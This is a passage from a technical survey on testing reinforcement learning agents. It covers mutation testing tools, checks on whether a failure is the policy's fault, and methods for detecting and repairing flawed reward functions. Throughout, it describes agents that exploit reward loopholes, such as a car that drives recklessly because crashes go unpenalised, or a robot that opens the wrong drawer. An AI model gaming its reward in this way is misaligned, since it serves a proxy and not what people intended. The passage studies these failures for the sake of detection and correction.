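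Kang and colleagues also compared the seeds that led to crashes and found almost no overlap between methods in any of the three tasks. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining them, for example MDPFuzz with QDFuzz. The recommendation is sensible given the different diversity scores, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because a CARLA configuration has 66 numbers and even two runs of random testing would hardly ever pick the same one. Measuring the overlap between two runs of the same method would show how much to expect by chance.

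### When is a failed test the policy's fault?

A test generator can also raise its score by producing situations that no agent could survive. Pang and colleagues try to prevent this when they create the tests. In BipedalWalker, they put flat ground between obstacles so that a good enough walker can always pass. In CARLA, the car starts at rest and the other cars won't cause a collision, so staying put is always safe. This guarantee doesn't hold in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, because they also count failing to reach the destination in time as a crash. Starting the car at rest also excludes faults that appear only when it is already moving at the start.

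The alternative is to check each failure afterwards. Researchers have proposed three kinds of evidence that the agent could have succeeded, and the Frozen Lake task shows how they differ. Suppose the ice isn't slippery and the agent has fallen into a hole.

Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy from the same starting configuration. If it crosses the lake, a safe route existed and the first agent was at fault. If it also falls in, they discard the test. This check requires no analysis of the task, which is useful in a simulator as complicated as CARLA, but it misses weaknesses the two policies share. For example, two agents trained on similar maps may both have learned to walk along the same dangerous edge.

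The check could discard many avoidable failures. On CARLA, the second policy failed about a third as often as the tested agent in random tests. If it failed only where the tested agent did, the check would discard about a third of the tested agent's failures, even if all of them were avoidable. The share could be higher for a fuzzer that looks for difficult situations.

The check can also lead testers to blame the agent wrongly. Mazouni and Gotlieb say they know of no way to control all of CARLA's randomness, including which way other cars turn at junctions, so the second policy might succeed only because it met easier traffic.

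In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues first use a search to solve the task without the agent. As Mazouni and colleagues describe it, the search tries actions in the simulator and backtracks from dead ends until it finds a complete solution. On Frozen Lake, this is a safe route across the ice. The tester then places the agent at points on the route where the search had to turn back from a hole. The agent can still cross safely from these points by following the rest of the route, so if it falls in, the agent is at fault.

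This method can find a weakness that every trained policy shares, because it doesn't need a policy to provide the solution. But it misses faults far from the route. If the search crosses near the top of the grid, an agent that always falls into a hole near the bottom can pass every test. Mazouni and colleagues add that the search can take a lot of computation and may not find any of these critical points. The solution may also depend on information that the agent doesn't have. For example, a search could steer the highway car away from a truck that its front camera can't see.

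In 2022, Eniser and colleagues proposed a metamorphic test that checks whether an agent fails an easier version of a problem it has already solved. The tester makes the solved problem easier, for instance by filling in one of the holes on a map, and runs the agent again. The agent's old route still works on the new map, so if the agent changes its route and falls into another hole, it has failed a problem it could have solved. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an agent can pass a difficult test and fail an easier one.

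The method requires no second policy or search, but it misses every fault that makes the agent fail both the harder and the easier version of a problem. An agent that falls into a hole on every map would never fail such a test, because it never solves the harder version. The tester also has to be certain that the new problem is easier. Filling in a hole on a fixed grid can't block a safe route, but removing a car from a busy road may let the others drive faster and make the road more dangerous.

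A single fault can escape all three checks. Suppose the agent always steps into a hole in the bottom row. A second agent with similar training may do the same, and the search may find a route along the top. Filling in a hole elsewhere makes no difference, because the agent fails on both maps.

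## Would the tests catch a fault if there were one?

When a set of tests finds no failures, either the agent is sound or the tests are weak. Mutation testing helps to tell which. The tester plants faults in copies of the system, runs the tests on every copy and counts how many faults the tests detect. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) traces the method to the 1970s, when researchers developed it for ordinary software.

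Each altered copy is a mutant, and the rule that produces it, such as "remove the discount factor", is a mutation operator. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The score of a set of tests is

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that are not equivalent to the original.

An equivalent mutant always gives the same output as the original program, so no test could kill it, and it is left out of the score. If a tester makes 60 mutants, 10 of them are equivalent and the tests kill 40, the score is 40/50, or 0.8. In practice the denominator is uncertain, because no procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant.

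Planted faults are usually small, and the method relies on two assumptions to connect them with real ones. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly correct, so real faults are small too. The second, known as the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones.

### Why one pair of agents is not enough

In ordinary software, a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant has detected the fault. Training an agent involves many random draws, so two agents trained by the same correct program can behave differently. If an agent trained by the mutant crashes more often than one trained by the original, the cause may be the planted fault or an unlucky random seed.

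Yuteng Lu and two colleagues published early versions of mutation testing for reinforcement learning in 2021 and 2022. *Testing-based Machine Learning Systems Safety Strengthening* (Lu, 2023) brings this work together. Some mutation operators disturb the states and rewards that reach the agent, as a faulty sensor might. Others change the agent itself, for example how it explores. An agent has no fixed set of test data, so the tests are whole environments, which the researchers designed by hand. A test environment kills a mutant if the mutant's average reward there is less than 80 per cent of the original agent's.

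This rule compares one mutant with one original. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, tried a similar rule on 20 pairs of agents, with a threshold of 90 per cent. When they removed the discount factor from PPO on CartPole, 13 of the 20 mutants fell below the threshold. A tester who trained only one pair would therefore have had about a 65 per cent chance of noticing the fault.

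Tambon and colleagues compared three rules:

- **Ratio.** A mutation counts as killed if at least 80 per cent of the mutants earn less than 90 per cent of the reward of their originals.
- **Reward test.** A statistical test compares the rewards of all 20 mutants with those of all 20 originals. The difference has to be both significant and fairly large.
- **Distance test.** The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1. The rule draws groups of ten agents, measures the distances between groups of originals and between originals and mutants, and tests whether the two sets of distances differ.

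Tambon and colleagues applied the rules to DQN, PPO and A2C on CartPole and Lunar Lander. Across 68 combinations of mutation, algorithm and task, the ratio killed 44, the reward test 49 and the distance test 57. They treat the extra kills as an improvement, but some may be false positives. The groups of ten overlap because they all come from the same 20 agents, which can make a chance difference look significant. Comparing two sets of unmutated agents would have shown how often each rule gives a false positive.

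### Combining faults

Tambon and colleagues built RLMutation, a tool with 11 operators based largely on published fault taxonomies and earlier tools. Four operators alter what the environment returns, for instance by adding noise to the reward or repeating an old observation. Five imitate mistakes in writing the algorithm, such as using the wrong loss function. The last two change the activation function or the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. The team left out some of Lu's operators because they were not based on real faults or would probably crash the program.

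The tool also generates test environments by changing physical settings such as the mass of the cart or the strength of gravity. It searches for settings at which the unmutated agents' rewards are just short of differing significantly from normal. An environment closer to the original would probably give the same verdicts as the original, and even a sound agent would struggle in one much further away.

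Under the reward test, all of these environments killed six of the mutations, including the wrong loss function, whatever the algorithm. Mutations that are killed in every environment don't help a tester choose between two sets of tests, so Tambon and colleagues took the mutations that only some environments killed and inserted them two at a time.

Two faults together can be harder to notice than either alone. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill one mutant, environments 2, 3 and 4 kill another, and only 2 and 3 kill the combination. The combination is "subsuming" because fewer environments kill it (two) than kill at least one of its parts (four). It is also strongly subsuming because every environment that kills it also kills both parts, so it could replace them in the test.

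Six of the 12 combinations tried with the reward test were subsuming, two of them strongly. With the distance test, 16 of 23 were subsuming, none of them strongly. These counts could easily change because each task had only four to nine environments, and a single changed verdict can make a combination subsuming.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DRLMutation*, used 107 operators that alter either the training process or the trained network. They tried them on five tasks, including driving in CARLA, and found that most could harm the agent's decisions without disturbing normal training. These mutants are useful because the learning curve doesn't reveal them.

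It is less certain whether such mutants resemble real faults. Panichella and Liem, writing about machine learning in general, accept that changing a finished model fits the original idea of mutation testing. But they point out that a training framework follows a strict procedure and would never swap an activation function or duplicate a layer, for example. Tests could score well on such mutants and still miss the mistakes developers make.

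### How μPRL decides whether a mutant is dead

μPRL, the tool that Thomas and colleagues built from their taxonomy of developers' faults, plants faults by changing training settings. Its eight operators are:

| What the operator changes | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | All |
| Length of training | All |
| Experience collected before learning starts | DQN, SAC, TQC |
| Exploration rate | DQN |
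| How often the target network gets new weights | DQN |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | PPO |
| Steps collected before each update | PPO |
| How closely the target network follows the main one | SAC, TQC |

The SAC and TQC algorithms handle continuous actions and combine Q-values with a policy network. For each operator, the team picked five changed values at random, such as a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, and called each one a configuration of the mutant.

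Ten original agents and ten mutants were trained for each configuration. Each mutant shared a random seed with one original, so the two trained from the same sequence of starting states. A mutant with shorter training used only the first part of that sequence.

The tests then run on both agents in a pair and count successes and failures. Fisher's exact test gives the probability p of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally reliable. The mutant is dead if p is below 0.05. Suppose the original succeeds in 48 of 50 tests and the mutant in 40:

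| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 2 |
| Mutant | 40 | 10 |

Here p is about 0.03, so the tests kill this mutant. If the mutant had succeeded in one more test, p would have been 0.051 and it would have survived. The result also depends on the number of tests. A mutant that succeeds in 42 of 50 tests survives, with p at 0.09, but at the same success rates over 100 tests, p falls to 0.008 and the tests kill it.

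A mutant sometimes does better than its original, perhaps because the original had an unlucky run. *muPRL* removes these pairs. If there are n pairs and the original is the weaker agent in w of them, the killing rate is

KR = pairs killed / (n − w).

The tests kill a configuration if KR is at least 0.5, even when KR is calculated from very few pairs. If six of ten mutants beat their originals and the tests kill two of the other four, KR is 0.5 and the configuration counts as killed, although the change helped more often than it hurt.

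Before scoring any tests, μPRL filters the mutants by replaying the starting states from training:

1. If the replay doesn't kill a configuration, μPRL labels it likely equivalent and drops it.
2. If the mutants fail, on average, in more than 90 per cent of the starting states where the originals succeed, μPRL labels the configuration trivial and drops it too.

The first filter in μPRL can discard a mutant that only a very good set of tests would kill, because a fault that shows only in rare conditions may go unnoticed in the replay. The filter would also drop most of the milder faults that Gou and Lu planted between environment and trainer, since those left the policies about as good as before.

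The mutation score averages the killing rates, first over the configurations of each operator and then over the operators:

MS = (1/|OP|) · Σ (1/|J|) · Σ KR,

where |OP| is the number of operators and |J| the number of configurations of one operator. Thomas and colleagues also rechecked the verdicts on about 1,700 mutant agents with bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the results many times. The two methods agreed in 88 per cent of cases, and Fisher's test was the one that reported a kill in 65 per cent of the disagreements.

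### Can the mutants tell good tests from bad?

Mutants are useful only if better tests kill more of them. Thomas and colleagues checked this with two test generators, one deliberately weak and one strong. The measure is

sensitivity = (MS of strong − MS of weak) / MS of strong,

and they set it to zero if the weak tests score higher. On CartPole with DQN, for example, the weak tests scored 0.50 on mutants that began learning at the wrong time and the strong tests scored 0.75. The sensitivity is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

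To build the weak set, they ran the original agent from 200 random starting states and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failure. In CartPole, that means the cart stayed well inside the track and the pole stayed close to upright. For the strong set, they trained a failure predictor for each mutant and used it to choose 100 tests, each the one it rated most dangerous out of 500 random candidates.

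| Task and algorithm | Weak score | Strong score | Sensitivity | Sensitivity of RLMutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | – |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 | – |
| Walking humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | – |
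| Walking humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – |

The sensitivities are averages over the operators, so they don't follow exactly from the two scores beside them.

CartPole barely separates good tests from bad ones. Its DQN agent was so weak that even easy tests killed most of the mutants, and its PPO agent was so robust that only 10 per cent of the configurations counted as killable. CartPole is also the most popular task in testing research, so many tools have been tried on it.

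The sensitivities on the other tasks look much better, but the choice of generators makes a large gap between the weak and strong test sets likely. The weak set consists of the easiest tests available. The strong set is twice the size, which alone makes a significant result on Fisher's test more likely. The strong generator also learned from each mutant's own failures, which a tester looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. A harder trial would compare two generators that a tester might have to choose between, such as MDPFuzz and random testing.

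The formula can also make a poor result look good. With SAC, the humanoid has the highest possible sensitivity because the weak tests killed nothing, yet the strong tests scored only 0.17. Each of these configurations had passed the first filter, which means that replaying the training states killed at least half of its counted pairs. The replay probably did better because training supplies far more than 100 starting states.

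Some scores are missing. With PPO on CartPole, the replay killed no mutant with a changed entropy bonus or number of steps per update, so the average covers only two of the four operators. For the humanoid trained with SAC, every killable change to the discount factor was trivial. With TQC, the replay killed no configuration for two of the operators, and neither set of tests killed any mutant with shortened training, so the sensitivity for that operator is undefined. The 0.50 in the last row therefore comes from the discount factor alone, on which the weak tests scored 0.10 and the strong tests 0.20.

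RLMutation's mutants hardly distinguished the two generators. On Lunar Lander with DQN, the weak tests killed every killable mutant and the strong tests only 82 per cent. Part of the difference between the two tools' results may come from the selection of mutants. *muPRL* removes trivial mutants from its own scores but describes no such step for RLMutation's. Each tool also used its own rules for what counts as killed. Even so, mutants that weak tests kill 83 to 100 per cent of the time can't help much in choosing between sets of tests.

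### Planting a fault in the reward

μPRL includes only one of the three reward faults that Thomas and colleagues proposed to plant, the changed discount factor. A program can change it without knowing the task, since it is one number in the settings. Somebody can leave out the highway car's collision penalty only if they know that the reward has such a term and where it is.

Mutating the discount factor is a poor substitute for mutating the rest of the reward. It can change which policy is best, but it can't reproduce a reward function that leaves out collisions. RLMutation's noisy reward can't either, because random noise that averages zero doesn't change the ranking of policies. Lu's thesis includes mutations of "reward rules", so the idea of mutating the reward itself is older than μPRL.

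Tests that kill μPRL's mutants might also detect a wrong reward, depending on how they evaluate a run. Suppose the highway car's original reward subtracts 1,000 points for a crash. The careful driver averages 110 points and never crashes. A mutant trained without the penalty becomes the reckless driver, which crashes in one episode out of ten.

A test that looks for collisions can kill this mutant, given enough runs. In 50 random tests, the mutant would typically crash five times and the original would never crash. Fisher's test then gives p = 0.056, so the mutant survives. With ten crashes in 100 tests, p is about 0.002, which is low enough to kill the mutant.

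A test based on the return can also give the wrong result if it uses the mutated reward. Under the original reward, the reckless driver averages 142.5 − 100 = 42.5 points, below the careful driver's 110. Under the mutated reward, it averages 142.5 and appears to be the better agent. The tester therefore has to score both agents with the original reward, even though the fault was planted in the scoring code.

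Outside an experiment, nobody knows which reward is sound. Mutation testing uses the original system as its standard and measures whether tests detect departures from it. If the designers forgot the collision penalty, the original agent is the reckless one. A mutant that happened to restore the penalty would crash less, and μPRL would remove the pair because the original did worse. Panichella and Liem raise a general form of this problem. In machine learning, nobody can say how close the original is to the behaviour that people want, so there is little basis for assuming that the program is nearly correct.

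Testers could still use reward mutants to find requirements missing from a set of tests. In the merging task that Pan and colleagues used, the flawed reward led the car to stop on the ramp, which avoided collisions but delayed its passengers. Tests that check only for collisions would pass this car, so the mutant would survive and the tester would see the need for a requirement about journey times. Pan and colleagues' nine flawed reward functions could serve as ready-made mutants, since each has a "true" reward to compare it with.

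However, the filter for equivalent mutants could miss this fault, because only the larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. If a tester trained the mutants with a small network, the replay might show too little difference from the originals, and μPRL would discard the faulty reward as likely equivalent. A larger network later trained on the same reward could still learn to stop the car on the ramp.

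## How is a wrong reward function detected and corrected?

The return can't reveal a wrong reward function, because a well-trained agent earns a high return whether or not the reward describes the task. Mutation testing can show whether a set of tests would detect a planted reward fault, but finding a real one requires information from outside the reward function. Testers have mainly obtained this from separate measures of success, human judgements of the agent's behaviour, and comparisons with other reward functions.

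### Measuring success separately

Pan and colleagues used a separate "true" reward to catch agents such as the merging car that stopped on the ramp. They sorted their nine flawed reward functions into three types, which they illustrate with traffic:

- **Wrong weights.** The reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, it may penalise acceleration too little, although acceleration increases carbon emissions.
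- **Wrong concept.** The reward measures something other than the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures only part of the area that matters. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, the agent may push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows, for each type, how often the true reward fell as the agents' networks grew:

| Type | Reward functions | True reward fell | True reward fell suddenly |
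|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights in the reward function look the least harmful here, but the sample is small and the result depends on what the researchers varied. In the Atari game Riverraid, when the penalty for jerky movement was too small, using larger networks did not lower the true reward, but training for longer did.

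A separate measure also depends on the judgment of the person who chooses it. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The flawed reward measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* later used the same simulator but treated cost as the flawed reward and health as the true one. An agent that protects the patient regardless of cost would therefore fail under Pan and colleagues' true reward but pass under the later paper's.

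The true reward may also be unavailable once an agent is in use. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their action probabilities differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic bottleneck task but 45 per cent on a task about pandemic restrictions. All three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. The samples were small, and a score of 81 per cent on one merging task meant that the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. A detector may also flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better.

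### When success and failure rise together

In Pan and colleagues' bad cases, the true reward fell. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault that a rising success rate can hide. They studied robot reward models, neural networks that use camera images to score how well a robot has followed an instruction. In one simulated task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1 per cent. The table shows how further training changed these rates, in percentage points.

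| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have approved all three rewards. Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Most of the failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance.

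A common form of training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each episode's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the episode's reward and β is the penalty's strength. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the episodes it can replace. Robometer gave an average reward of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to episodes with the wrong drawer and 0.32 across all episodes, so training made both successes and wrong drawers more frequent.

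A developer can therefore check the reward model before training by running the initial policy, labelling the outcome of each episode, and comparing the reward model's average score for each kind of outcome. This check took 120 to 512 episodes, while one training run took 5,040. Luo and colleagues predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and made seven of the predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

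However, the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the tester has to know which outcomes can replace one another. An episode with the wrong drawer could replace any other episode, but the initial stacking policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mainly replaced a correct one. A tester who compared the wrong groups could get the opposite prediction.

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without labels. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. The upper drawer, which had been partly open from the start, now looked as if the robot had never moved it, so opening it further earned little. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9. On a physical robot, the initial policy opened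 the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained with the original Robometer and 10.8 per cent for those trained with the repaired reward. The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it addresses only this kind of mistake.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can judge behaviour before any agent carries it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST for reward functions that a program learns from people:

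1. Record random behaviour and use it to train a model of the environment.
2. Use the model to imagine four kinds of episode. These are the ones with the highest predicted reward, the ones with the lowest, the ones on which several copies of the reward model disagree most, and the ones least like anything labelled so far.
3. Have a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrain the reward model on the labels.
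4. Repeat this until the person is satisfied, and only then let an agent use the reward.

The episodes with the highest predicted reward are the most useful for finding reward hacking. If the person labels one of them unsafe, the reward is wrong for that episode. Developers could also search for high-scoring episodes under a handwritten reward. With the highway reward, they would find fast cars that crash in the last second.

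In one test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately started the agent far from the trap in training and close to it in the test, so the gap between the methods would probably be smaller in an ordinary task.

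The labels in the ReQueST experiments came from a program that knew the true reward, and real people may struggle to judge generated episodes that look strange. ReQueST worked best in a car racing game when it generated only events that were possible under its model, but in the trap task it had to generate positions that the agent couldn't have reached in training. Its first step uses random behaviour, which can be dangerous outside a simulator.

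### Looking inside a learned reward

When the reward is a neural network, developers can examine which inputs affect its output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They then drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the predicted reward.

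The maps suggested that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after each move. This was odd, because the agent covers the goal block when it arrives, so only the picture before the move shows where the block is. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to give a reward of 1 when no goal block is visible and 0 when one is. They tested this with edited pictures. When they deleted the block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. When they added a second block, it gave about 0, although the agent was standing on the first.

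An agent trained on this learned reward might destroy the goal if it could. But the defect that the inspection found, though real, made little practical difference in a new version of the grid with two goal blocks, where a policy trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

The same thing happened with the Atari game Seaquest, where the network had learned to base its predictions on the score display. When the researchers hid the display, the predicted rewards became noisy. A policy trained on these noisy rewards still earned 540 points, or 58 per cent of what a policy trained on the true reward earned under the same conditions. With the display visible, the figure was 41 per cent.

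Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", since the methods can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to. Saliency maps also treat every change in the output as equally important. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but swapping only the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it completely.

### The distance between two reward functions

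Researchers often evaluate a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain why this can mislead in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. A poor training run can also make a sound reward look bad.

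They therefore compare reward functions directly, using a measure called EPIC. It first removes the effect of potential-based shaping, the method of adding small rewards for progress that leaves the best policy unchanged. Each reward becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is

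D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together exactly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

The highway car shows how much depends on the chosen steps. Suppose the designers' reward gives 1 for a fast step and −1 for a slow one, including 1 for a step that ends in a fast crash. The reward they should have written gives −10 for the crash and is otherwise the same. Both depend only on the new state, so the first stage just subtracts a constant. If the steps without a crash are half fast and half slow, the distances are:

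| Share of steps that end in a crash | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.82 |

Records of careful driving can make two different rewards look identical if the rewards differ only in situations that careful drivers avoid. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The measured distance between the two rewards was 0.017 using steps from random behaviour, 0.00005 using steps from an expert, and 0.397 using a mixture of both. Agents trained on Mirage did badly, with an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

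*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that sampling more widely also causes a problem, because EPIC then evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate.

A small distance does come with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for the wrong reward, it loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

points of true return. Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the chosen steps cover the agents' behaviour poorly. The guarantee is weak, though. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is at least 1,600 × D. No two policies can differ by more than 200 points in that case, so the formula says nothing useful about distances above 0.125.

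Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Their method also ignores differences that average out over chance. For example, if an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 0 and 10 have the same effect on the choice of policy as rewards of 5 and 5. The method adjusts each reward to remove such differences and the effects of shaping, giving c(R). One version of the distance is then

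d = ½ · ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero only when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that replacing one reward with the other can do little harm, while a large one means that the replacement does a lot of harm for at least one pair of policies. In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss. A STARC distance reached 0.86, or 0.87 with a different way of measuring size.

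The guarantees apply to exact distances, which are hard to calculate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. The estimate should have been 0 but was 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, so they could help a developer choose among candidates.

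Both measures have the same main limitation: somebody has to supply the right reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without one, developers could compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in a large group of rewards that agree. This is risky if the methods make the same mistake. Knox and colleagues examined driving rewards that came mostly from different research teams, and most of these rewards scored a crash higher than staying parked.

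### Reviewing the design

Knox and colleagues found this mistake with one of eight checks, most of which don't require a trained agent. The table shows the checks applied to the highway car.

| Check | Result for the highway car |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe a way of behaving instead of measuring the outcome? | Partly, since it pays for speed and not for arriving |
| Does it rank episodes as people would? | No, since a fast crash at step 120 beats a careful drive |
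| How much risk does it accept? | Fast driving pays until the chance of a crash reaches 53 per cent |
| Do trained agents show a loophole? | The reckless driver never slows down |
| Is anything missing? | Collisions |
| Does it count anything twice? | No, but separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | A reader would have to ask them |
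| Is the description complete? | Nobody can calculate a return without knowing how long a time step lasts |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Thirteen clearly rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers the researchers studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, end-of-episode conditions and time step.

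All eight teams that explained their design process used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove well. Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find a loophole that the trial versions did not find.

Language models now write reward functions too, and reviewers can check these in the same way. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) informally sorted the components of 200 such functions for a racing game. Common ones included avoiding collisions, making progress, overtaking cleanly and staying near the centreline. Knox and colleagues had reviewed a similar centreline reward, whose designers admitted that it kept their racing cars from taking the best line. Listing a function's components can show that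 it lacks a term for collisions, but not whether an existing term has enough weight.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes a stricter test in a system called Eureka. A language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each, then uses the environment's own measure of success to choose which function to keep and modify. The resulting rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. Eureka could still keep a reward that causes harm the measure doesn't capture. The survey contrasts Eureka with Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, two systems in which models write constraints for robots. Code-as-Monitor confirms that the generated code runs, but neither system checks whether the constraint matches what the task requires.

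### How large should the crash penalty be?

Once a review shows that the highway reward leaves out collisions, the obvious correction is to subtract C points for each crash. The reckless driver averages 142.5 points and crashes in 10 per cent of its drives, so its new average is 142.5 − 0.1C. This is lower than the careful driver's 110 only if C is more than 325.

Now suppose that further training makes the fast driver more skilful, so that it crashes in only 1 per cent of drives. Its average without a penalty rises to 149.25, and C has to be more than 3,925 for the careful driver to win. For a crash probability of p, the requirement is

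C > 40/p − 75.

| Fast driver's crash probability | Smallest penalty that makes the careful driver better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 325 |
| 1% | 3,925 |
| 0.1% | 39,925 |

A developer who tunes the penalty by watching agents might settle on 1,000 because the agent then slows down. But with that penalty, any fast driver that crashes in fewer than 3.7 per cent of drives earns more reward than the careful one, and longer training may produce such a driver. The penalty has been fitted to the agents seen so far, a problem Knox and colleagues describe for driving rewards generally. They add that the true reward shouldn't change whenever the policy improves.

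It makes more sense to first choose the highest crash rate the designers would accept in exchange for the fast driver's extra 40 points. The penalty should then make the two drivers' average scores equal at that rate. If the designers would accept one crash in a million drives, the penalty has to be about 40 million points.

A crash penalty of 40 million makes learning difficult. A car that drives at 25 miles per hour earns −150, which is better than a fast driver's score if the fast driver crashes more than about 7.5 times in a million drives. An agent that is still learning crashes far more often, so it may learn to drive slowly and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value during training. The developer must also check that the training program doesn't clip rewards, because a limit of 1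 would reduce the penalty to 1.

### Constraints, shaping and learned corrections

A constraint lets designers state the acceptable risk directly. The agent maximises its speed points while keeping its crash probability below a limit. The training program can enforce this by raising the penalty while the agent crashes too often and lowering it otherwise, so nobody has to guess C. However, the constraint does not reward the agent for doing better than the limit. If the limit is 1 per cent, a fast driver that crashes in 0.9 per cent of drives ranks above the careful driver that never crashes. A limit of zero avoids this, but no finite number of test drives can confirm that an agent meets it. A constraint on crashes also does not prevent other harms that the designers forgot.

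Potential-based shaping can't correct the highway reward, because it doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. It suits a reward that ranks behaviour correctly but that the agent can't learn from. For example, a potential that falls as the car gets too close to the one in front could lower the agent's reward before a crash. The collision penalty would still have to be added separately.

The third option is to learn the correction from people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designers' reward and adds a learned term:

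new reward = old reward + g(s, a, s′).

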